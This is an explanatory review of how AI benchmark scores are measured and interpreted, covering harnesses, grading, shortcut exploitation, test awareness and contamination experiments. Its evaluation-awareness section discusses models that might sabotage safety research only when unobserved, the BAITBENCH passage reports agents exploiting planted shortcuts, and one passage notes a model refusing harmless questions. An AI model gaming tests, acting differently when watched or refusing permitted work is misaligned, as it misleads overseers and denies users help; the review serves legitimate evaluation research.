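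Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time. Each method estimated abilities from the other 18 tasks and learned how those abilities related to the missing task from the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on it. It then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a rival method that also summarises benchmark scores, and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but chance could easily produce the difference (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average advantage came from a single task, on working out when events happened. These results strongly support using more than size to predict scores, but give little reason to prefer the structured model to its rival.

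### From a common factor to a general ability

Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models scored higher on their general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. They took this as a sign that larger models have more general ability, much as animals with denser networks of neurons seem to be more intelligent. This is a good reply to the argument from size. If larger models do better because they have more ability, controlling for size also removes much of the variation in ability.

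The same problem arises with school test scores. Vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, so scores on them correlate strongly among pupils aged six to sixteen. The correlation is lower among ten-year-olds alone, but this is consistent with older children really being more able, whether they have more of one general ability or of two separate ones.

Such a comparison can show whether benchmarks still have anything in common after the adjustment. Adjusting for model size lowered the average rank correlation among Kearns's 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, similarly adjusted for release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Among 19 models on five benchmarks, the share of variation along the main dimension fell from 90% to 77%. Neither size nor date explains all of the agreement between benchmarks.

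The remaining agreement could still have causes other than a general ability. Krakauer points out that language models learn from much the same internet text and that companies tune them to well-known benchmarks. A company that buys better training data for mathematics, coding and science at once will raise all three scores, even if the model learns the three skills separately. A shared test format could also produce agreement. All the BIG-Bench Hard tasks in Kearns's data were multiple choice. If all the tests in the invented example had been multiple choice, skill with that format would have had a loading of 0.8 on every test and looked like a general ability.

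Counting related models as independent can also make correlations misleading. If 500 models were close copies of only two originals, almost any two tests would correlate at nearly 1 or −1, because the data would in effect consist of two points. To reduce this problem, Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing those with very similar scores or names. Two larger samples gave similar results. But differently named models can come from the same original, so the number of independent cases is probably well below 591. Desai and colleagues accounted for related models by resampling whole families when they calculated margins of error for their rank correlations.

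In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised an objection to Spearman's argument that would apply even with a perfect sample. He showed that tests can correlate without any general ability if each one draws on many small skills and the sets overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5, which is close to the average for human intelligence tests. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but that factor would only summarize the overlap. Krakauer distinguishes this kind of statistical factor from a single capacity that causes the scores. As with θ, a good statistical fit can't show which of the two a general factor is.

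Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning the accumulated results of training.

A general factor can be useful for prediction whatever its cause, as long as the abilities keep rising together. Krakauer argues that the abilities are becoming less correlated. On four benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and scores on some of these benchmarks were clustering near the maximum, which by itself weakens correlations.

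Krakauer also reports that after removing the main dimension from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But removing that dimension would produce an average correlation of about −1/4 even without specialisation, because when five tests load almost equally on it, what is left of each model's scores must add up to almost zero. If abilities were separating, a model's mathematics score would become a worse guide to its coding ability, but it will take many more recent models to tell whether this is happening.

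## Experiments that change the test and keep the model fixed

Researchers can measure how a test's format affects scores by giving one model the same questions with and without answer options. If only the format changes, any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the format. Correlations can't show how much of the agreement between two multiple-choice benchmarks comes from their shared format. Researchers use the same experimental design to study wording, tools, compute limits, graders and clues that a task is a test.

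### Estimating the effect of a condition

Let Yᵢ(A) be a model's score on item i under condition A, and Yᵢ(B) its score on the same item under condition B. For n items, the estimated effect of switching from A to B is the average difference:

effect = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A))

In an invented example, a model answers 500 science questions with answer options and again without them. It gets 300 right with the options (60%) and 270 without (54%), so removing them costs it 6 points. To find the margin of error, the tester counts the questions whose result changed. The model got 50 right only with the options and 20 only without them, so the standard error is

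√(50 + 20 − (50 − 20)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.0165, or 1.65 points

The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a loss of 9.2. If the tester had used a different set of 500 questions for each format, it would run from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 12.1. That interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. Reusing the questions narrows the interval because a question that is hard in one format is usually hard in the other. When attempts are too expensive to repeat, the tester can assign each item to one condition at random, but needs more items for the same precision.

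The estimate assumes that nothing else changes between conditions, including the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for it had started going to a newer model. A tester who ran one condition before such a switch and the other after it would mistake the difference between the two models for an effect of the condition. Running both conditions at the same time avoids this.

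The average score can barely change even when many individual results do. On Web of Lies, the model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong. Suppose a tester rephrases each question to reverse its correct answer, and the model still always answers "Yes". Its score rises from 122 out of 250 to 128, a gain of 2.4 points, although the result on every item has changed. It is therefore worth also counting the changed results and comparing that number with how many change when the tester runs the same version twice.

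### Rewording the questions

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned questions from the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated versions with different names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when the numbers changed. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

A model that had only memorised the original questions would do worse on the new versions, but so would a competent one if the new versions were harder. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and an extra sentence adds something to consider. To account for this, a tester can keep the number of steps and the size of the numbers the same, or compare the suspected model with one that can't have seen the originals. For example, if the suspected model falls from 90% to 80% and the comparison model from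 85% to 83%, about 2 of the 10 points may come from added difficulty, which leaves 8 to explain. This assumes that the rewriting makes the questions harder for both models equally.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues used this kind of rewording to test much newer models on much easier questions. Their benchmark has 544 items in 136 families. Each family has an original item and three variants that keep the task the same but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. A typical task is to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count those with no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a family only if at least three out of four people solved the original.

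They gave each item six times to 18 models. If a model gets an item right c times out of six, its single-try accuracy is c/6. The chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying these chances for the four items in a family gives the chance that all 16 attempts are right.

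The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the items correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 attempts at a family of four items right only 86% of the time. Much of that gap comes from having to solve four different items, since the same models averaged 95.5% when they only had to solve one item four times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries, 97.5% on four attempts at the same item and 92.4% on whole families, so it mostly failed the same few items every time. Weaker models were less consistent, and across all 18 models about half of the shortfall came from items that a model solved on some attempts but not others.

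Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, because the models succeeded at least once in nearly every family. That standard is generous, since one success in 16 attempts across four different items meets it. A model that misreads the same picture six times out of six may well be unable to read that picture. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three items together.

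That variant was clearly harder for the models, even though reviewers had judged its task logic to be the same. But overall, rewording did not make the items harder. For the 12 best models, scores on originals and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. The original was the most-failed item in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance with four items per family. This similarity is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept originals and variants only if at least one model in a trial group had failed them.

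People's results can't show whether a particular variant is harder for a model. People attempted only the originals, and the models were no more accurate on the originals that all four people solved (89% correct) than on those that three solved (93%).

The experiment is good evidence against reading a single-try score of 97% as mastery of these simple tasks. It does not show how often a model will fail in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose items that models fail. It also does not show that people are more reliable, because they were right on 90.8% of single tries at the final originals and nobody tested them on whole families.

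### How much the model may think

Testers can set how much effort many models put into writing out their reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues compared effort settings on the same items. Raising the effort from low to high improved the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on whole families of mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The low-effort score therefore greatly understated what the model could do on the mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the main cause of its mistakes on vision tasks must be something other than low effort.

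The choice of effort setting can reverse a ranking. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon got 86.8% of all families right and GPT-6.2 Astra got 74.3%. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led 92.4% to 85.8%. But "low" does not mean the same amount of computing for every model. At that setting, Gemini 4 Neon produced an average of 787 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) and GPT-6.2 Astra produced 14. Companies count tokens differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A fair comparison at equal amounts of computing would require setting each model's reasoning allowance directly.

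### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to its provider. The model scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an announcement by the benchmark's makers quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

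To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester has to run the same model on the same games with the same effort setting in both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives such results for the model's predecessor:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
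| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The headline comparison for GPT-6 Astra is between 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% in the adapted harness at high effort. When effort is equal, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points depending on the effort level, so this model has no single "harness effect". Extra reasoning raised scores a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapted one, where scores were already close to the limit.

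Even with equal effort, the comparison doesn't show which part of the harness is responsible. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and also condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which switching on both features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Separating their effects would require testing the model with neither feature, with each one alone, and with both. The effects may not simply add up, since retained reasoning makes a conversation longer and may make compaction more useful.

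The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same harness features in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%. That score came from the public games and GPT-6 Astra's 98.6% came from different ones, but a difference of 60 points is hard to explain without a better model. Conversely, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming the harness, so a reader could credit the whole 92-point gain to the new model. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra gained about 55 points over GPT-5.6 Sol.

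OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize leaves out features specific to one provider to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's settings are the right choice for predicting how a model will do in its products. A common harness helps when comparing companies because nobody can tailor it to one model. But OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so discarding that reasoning may hurt them more than models that rely on it less. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, which is the best solution as long as it labels which is which.

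Results like these can also refute the claim that a low score measures a lack of ability. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, which accounted for much of its low score on unfamiliar games. That score had looked like evidence that the model could not learn such games.

### Scores without the intended skill

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in a test and check whether a high score survives its removal. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven AI agents to write programs that predict a value from a table of data. In one task, the value was

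y = learnable signal + source offset + noise

The learnable signal depended on 50 numbers in each row. The source offset was a random amount shared by all rows from the same source, such as one device. The public test used the same sources as the training data, so an agent could do well by looking up each source's average instead of learning how the 50 numbers affected the outcome. A hidden test used new sources, where the lookup was useless.

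Across three tasks with different shortcuts, AI judges classified 57.1% of the submitted programs as exploiting a shortcut. On the two tasks that involved predicting a quantity, the typical error of the programs they flagged rose by a median of 1.005 on the hidden test, compared with 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference is weak evidence that their classifications were correct. But the drop in performance does not depend on their classifications, because each program stayed the same while the test data changed.

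In the third task, the labels were coin flips. No program could learn to predict them, so any consistent accuracy above 50% on the public test had to come from fitting that test's labels. For programs that the judges counted as exploiting this, accuracy was a median of 25 points lower on the hidden test. A program can therefore get a high public score with no predictive skill. Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so their percentages do not show how many scores on ordinary benchmarks have this problem.

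### Changing the grader

Testing the effect of a grader doesn't require running the model again, because only the marks change. Prasad and colleagues had a third AI judge, from a different model family than any of their agents, reassess 1,258 runs. It classified 59.5% as exploiting a shortcut, close to the original 57.1%. The exception was the coin-flip task, where one of the original judges counted 11.7% of runs as exploiting a shortcut and the other counted 21.0%. They probably differed because it was less clear what should count as exploitation on this task, where agents often read the test labels without building them into the final program.

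Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 check the answers marked wrong, and it judged about 3% of them possibly right. Because the check covered only these answers, it could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Scores also depended on how missing answers were counted. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions or ran out of space before answering. Its score for whole families was 63.0% when these cases counted as failures and 67.4% when they counted as correct. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who needs an answer, but the higher one may be closer to what the model can do.

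### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested and may act on that knowledge. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied it in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, carried out at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They placed four models from 2025 in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research.

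One measure of awareness is how often a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, the researchers also asked models directly. They either showed a model two records of an AI at work and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or showed it one record and asked whether it came from a test.

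A model may recognize a test from its artificial surroundings or from a task that mostly occurs in tests. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took real coding sessions from their own institute and ran the same tasks in their simulation. The best model identified the simulated session only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the surroundings provided few clues. When the simulation contained sabotage scenarios, every model distinguished it from real work more accurately, mainly because of the nature of the task.

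Awareness of being tested can distort predictions when it changes behaviour and is more common in tests than in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, it will misbehave in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of test cases but 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% of real ones. If it suspected a test equally often in both, the two rates would match. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that clues in the task itself should arouse the same suspicion in real use when the same tasks occur there.

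To show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, a tester has to keep the task fixed, vary the clues and compare what the model does, not just measure recognition. Souly and colleagues varied the realism of their scenarios, but found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so they had no sabotage rates to compare. Their result is mildly reassuring about these models, but a model that sabotages work only when it is confident that nobody is checking could still have passed.

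### Why these experiments do not explain training

Changing the harness showed why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3, and changing the test data showed which programs had relied on a shortcut. Neither kind of experiment can explain why GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness. OpenAI may have used better training data, a new training method or a larger model, and testers cannot vary any of these by changing the test.

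## Experiments that change how a model is trained

To find out how much of GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol came from better training data, OpenAI would have to retrain Astra without that data and compare the scores. This kind of experiment, which changes the model and keeps the test fixed, provides the most direct evidence for a causal reading. It usually costs too much at the scale of leading models, so researchers run cheaper versions that depend on extra assumptions.

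### The effect of a training change

A single training run reveals only one of a model's two potential outcomes, the scores it would get with and without a certain change to its training. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of the change as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the score with the change a, y(∅) is the score without it, and E is the average over random variation between runs. The symbol ψ stands for the training recipe, everything the developer controls, such as the model's architecture, data and settings. The effect depends on the recipe, so adding algebra problems may help a model trained on few of them but not one trained on millions.

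Two runs of the same recipe can produce different scores because training starts from random values and takes the data in random order. If each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of two recipes has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, so a gain of three points could easily be chance. With five runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 0.95 points. A longer test would not reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

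Pairing the runs can reduce the noise. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses five pairs. Both runs in a pair start from the same model and train on the same background text in the same order, but one also trains on questions from the reading benchmark SQuAD. The starting model's training data may already have included SQuAD, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional exposure.

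### When a difference is an effect

The difference between two groups of runs equals the effect under four identification assumptions.

Exchangeability means that the two groups of models would have scored the same on average if they had received the same training. It fails if a developer tries a new method only on its most promising models. Positivity means that both versions of the training occur. If a company uses its new data in every run, nobody can tell from its records how the models would do without that data.

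Consistency means that the observed score of a run with the change equals its potential outcome with the change, which requires the change to be the same in every run. If "more mathematics data" means textbooks in some runs and exam questions in others, the average does not measure the effect of either. No interference means that changing one run does not affect the results of another. This assumption fails if one model writes training data for the next.

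When researchers randomly assign the change to training runs, they get exchangeability on average, and positivity as long as both groups contain runs. A controlled rerun achieves much the same by holding everything else fixed. In both cases, researchers still have to define the change clearly and keep the runs separate.

In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) call an effect identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In their example of an effect that is not identifiable, an AI judge favours long answers and no unbiased human ratings exist. Having the judge rate more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

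### Small models in place of large ones

The most common way to save money is to run the experiment on a smaller model, which König and colleagues call a proxy model. Enough runs can establish the effect in the small model beyond doubt. It is less certain that the large model's recipe would show the same effect, or one that researchers can predict from the small models.

Researchers can sometimes predict a large model's performance from smaller training runs. König and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts work best when they predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and when the mix of training data stays the same.

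Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, give an example of how a small experiment can mislead. They trained one model with 125 million parameters on a large collection of web text, and another on a version with more of the near-duplicates removed. The original collection produced the better model, both by loss and on five benchmarks. But when they slightly raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, the version with fewer near-duplicates produced the better model. Developers tune the learning rate for their large models, so the small experiment could have led them to choose the wrong data.

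Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step:

change in loss ≈ −ηg + (η²/2)h

The learning rate is η, g measures how well the training data push the model in a useful direction, and h measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose dataset A has g = 1 and h = 4, and dataset B has g = 0.8 and h = 1. At η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.080 with A and 0.075 with B, so A is better. At η = 0.2, it falls by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B, so B is better.

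They fix this by training the small models with a tiny learning rate, so that the term with η² hardly matters. Across 23 datasets, the small models' ranking of the data then had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with a billion parameters. This result is useful for choosing data, but a billion parameters is still small, and the ranking used loss rather than benchmark scores.

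A change in training can also have no effect on models below a certain size. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replaced 0.09% of the training data with synthetic mathematics problems. Models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve such problems, while one with 179 million did not. A researcher who trained only the smallest model might have concluded that the problems were useless. More runs at that size would have made the researcher more confident in this mistake, which only training a larger model could reveal.

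### Cheaper changes in place of the real one

Researchers can also keep the large model and substitute a different change to its training. To learn what a set of documents contributes to pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, they would have to restart pretraining. Instead, they often continue training a partly trained model, or fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of data. This makes it less safe to assume that the substitute, or proxy treatment, has the same effect as the original change.

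In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and found that they gradually forgot benchmark questions. To see whether a larger model would too, they used a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, instead of training one from scratch. They showed it benchmark questions four times, and its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about two points. This matches the pattern in the small models, but nobody trained the seven-billion-parameter model from scratch to compare the exact numbers.

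König and colleagues cite privacy research as an example of how such experiments can fail. Researchers often test how readily a model repeats personal information by fine-tuning it several times on the same sensitive text. In pretraining, a model is typically trained on a text once and then on a great deal of other material. The fine-tuned model therefore retains far more of the text, and the experiment overstates the risk from pretraining. Experiments that fine-tune a model on benchmark questions can overstate contamination in the same way.

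Measuring a substitute for the outcome has similar risks. For example, methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a few questions tend to fail for the best models, so a developer who relies on them may overlook the version of its training that worked best.

### Comparisons inside a single run

Some effects of training can be estimated from a single run. A researcher can add a random half of a benchmark's questions to the training data, then compare the finished model's accuracy on the two halves. This comparison estimates the average effect of including a question, but not the effect for any particular question. Because the experiment randomizes questions rather than models, it cannot estimate the effect of anything that applies to the whole run, such as a larger model.

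The assumption of no interference may fail in these experiments, because training on one question changes the model that answers all the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one training run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and still reproduced the main results of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. They also tested for interference by briefly training a partly trained model on the data from one experiment at a time, and found no sign that any experiment's data changed the outcomes of the others.

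The same test showed a lot of interference between benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A researcher who used ARC-Challenge as the unexposed comparison would underestimate the effect of exposure by that amount.

Interference can also lower scores on unseen questions. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that were identical except that one model in each pair also saw test questions, with the number of copies assigned at random. On WinoGrande, the exposed models did worse than the unexposed ones on questions that neither had seen. Comparing seen and unseen questions within an exposed model would therefore exaggerate the gain from exposure. Comparing the two models shows this effect but requires a second training run.

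When researchers have not assigned the data at random, they need an assumption other than exchangeability. König and colleagues describe two designs from economics that Lesci and colleagues applied to language models. One of them, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over time. Suppose a model's accuracy at completing certain documents rises from 40% to 52% after it trains on them, while its accuracy on documents it has not yet seen rises from 41% to 45%. The estimated effect of training on the documents is 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. This assumes that accuracy would have risen equally on both groups if the model had not trained on the first.

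Regression discontinuity uses an arbitrary cutoff. A language model reads text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and designers typically add the most frequent pieces until it is full. Pieces that just made the vocabulary hardly differ from those that just missed it, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of having a separate entry. The result may not hold for pieces far from the cutoff.

### LeakScale: exposure as a treatment

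In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) designed an experiment to measure how much exposure to a benchmark changes a model's score on it. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task shows a meaningless key and four values, one of which makes the program behave correctly. A private list matches each key to its correct value, and the task contains no clues to the match. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

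For each language, Singh divided the 1,024 tasks into two halves, balanced by program structure, correct value and the position of that value among the options. Singh then trained one copy of the model on the answers to the first half and another on the answers to the second. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. Each copy's training data included every answer in its half in two formats, 32 times each, and the same kinds and amounts of unrelated material as the other copy's.

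Each task thus has one score from an exposed adapter and one from an unexposed adapter. The experiment estimates the average difference between the two scores over the 1,024 tasks in a language.

Each comparison is within a single task, so the exposed tasks can't be easier than the unexposed ones. Both scores come from models with additional training, so the general effect of that training also cancels out.

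Singh used two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma 4 31B, and collected 16 answers per task from each adapter. The model only had to choose one of four values to insert into a program. Before the experiment, Singh had run each program with all four values on hidden data, which was eight databases for an SQL task and 16 sets of records for a Python task. Singh included a task in the benchmark only if one value gave the right output on all the hidden data and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of it. An answer counted as correct only if its program passed on all the hidden data.

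Singh also tested the adapters on reworded versions of the tasks and on versions with renamed tables, columns or fields. The key and its value stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on the original tasks and the effect of exposure on all three versions in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Model and tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect, original | Effect, reworded | Effect, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
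| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 (2.78 to 3.66) | 3.21 (2.80 to 3.62) | 3.28 (2.85 to 3.72) |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 (5.71 to 8.68) | 7.50 (6.06 to 8.94) | 2.80 (1.80 to 3.80) |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 (9.85 to 11.47) | 10.31 (9.47 to 11.16) | 5.60 (5.08 to 6.11) |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 (2.97 to 5.56) | 4.09 (2.88 to 5.30) | 4.51 (3.26 to 5.76) |

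If a model recalls a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k), a gain of 0.75k over guessing. The largest effect, 10.66 points, therefore corresponds to recalling about 14% of the answers, and the smallest to about 4%, even though each adapter had seen every answer 64 times. The effects vary too much between models and languages to give a general correction for contaminated scores.

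This is strong evidence that exposure raised these scores, but weaker evidence of how much. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the benchmark, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Singh also chose how strongly to apply each adapter and how much randomness to allow in the answers, and other choices might have given larger or smaller effects. Each adapter was trained on all the tasks in its half, and those tasks could interfere with one another, so the estimate is for exposing half the benchmark at once. Training a finished model on answers is also a proxy for ordinary contamination, in which a benchmark page appears among trillions of words of training data.

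### Does the effect of contamination fade?

Bordt and colleagues studied contamination during pretraining in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 other questions out. When trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla guideline), the largest model correctly answered 52.1% of the unseen questions, 67.6% of those it had seen four times and 95.4% of those it had seen 144 times.

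The effect shrank with more training data. For a model with 124 million parameters, seeing questions 12 times added 18 points at twice the guideline amount of data, but had no clear effect at 15 times the guideline. In another run, the model saw the questions early and then trained only on clean text. After a further five times the guideline amount of data, even 144 exposures no longer gave a measurable advantage. Many recent models are trained on far more than the guideline amount, reportedly over ten times as much for Llama 3 70B.

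A leak shortly before the end of training is also more worrying than an early one. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted the test questions during different quarters of training. The finished model had not retained those from the first quarter, but it retained more from the last quarter than when the questions were spread over the whole run.

A model may retain something that its score no longer shows. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens each, with and without test questions. For the contaminated versions, the first two billion tokens included five copies of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, and five of MBPP, a Python benchmark. The contaminated versions' scores jumped and then fell back to about the level of the clean versions.

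Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on practice problems that did not include the test questions. The contaminated models pulled ahead again, usually by two to four points. The margins of error leave out variation between training runs, so a single two-point gap is weak evidence. However, gaps appeared in both model families and in both subjects. Companies train their models further in similar ways before releasing them, so early contamination may affect published scores.

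In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) included copies of the competition mathematics benchmark MATH in pretraining from the start. Further training on MATH's practice problems then improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but worsened them for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were apparently forgetting solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and the experiment measured loss rather than accuracy, so this result complicates the previous study's finding but does not directly contradict it.

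### Correcting a contaminated score

If developers know which questions leaked, they can drop them, which works when the leaked questions are a random sample of the benchmark but not when they are unusually hard or easy. Suppose 150 of a benchmark's 500 questions leaked. Without the leak, a model would solve 30 of those 150 and 280 of the other 350, for a score of 62%. With the leak, it gets all 150 right and scores 86%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 280/350, or 80%, which is still 18 points too high.

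Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose replacing the results on leaked questions with estimates of what the model would have got without the leak. Their formula is

corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ]

For each question, p is the probability that it leaked, c is the estimated chance that a clean model would answer it correctly, and y is the actual result. In the example, p is 1 and c is 0.2 for each leaked question, which brings the score back to 62%.

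To estimate p, a developer adds a few randomly chosen test questions to the training data and compares the model's predictions on them with its predictions on unseen questions. Ten such examples were enough to calibrate a simple method. Wei, Li and colleagues checked the corrected scores against those of the *Hubble* models' clean twins, which were trained without the test questions. The method recognised questions that a model had seen 64 or 256 times almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on those it had seen once. It requires control over the training data, so outsiders can't use it on a finished model.

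### A higher score without more ability

A training change can raise a score without improving the underlying ability. In LeakScale, training on the leaked answers could not have improved that ability, because the tasks require no skill that a model could learn from those answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH jumped after a model was trained on about 100 copies of the benchmark. As a check, they rephrased the problems or changed the numbers, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for models that had not been trained on it. This rules out a useful gain in mathematical ability, although models this small solve almost no competition problems even without such changes.

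A gain that persists when tasks are reworded is harder to interpret, because it does not establish that the model has an ability. In LeakScale, the effect was about as large on reworded tasks as on the originals because the models could still look up the value for the same key.

Better evidence comes from unexposed tests of the same construct. Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the contaminated models' advantage on GSM8K with their advantage on GSMPlus, another mathematics test:

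d = advantage on GSM8K − advantage on GSMPlus

If contamination adds four points on GSM8K and one on GSMPlus, the difference, d, is 3, which suggests that about three of the four points are specific to GSM8K, the leaked test. HumanEval was used in the same way for Python. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also had an advantage on the other tests, though a smaller one.

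Kocyigit and Yildirim attribute part of the advantage on the other tests to real improvement. They may be right, but GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals could help models answer them. The leaked questions also used the same prompt as the tests, so the models may have become familiar with it. The gain on HumanEval is more convincing because it is a separate benchmark, though the researchers formatted it to match MBPP.

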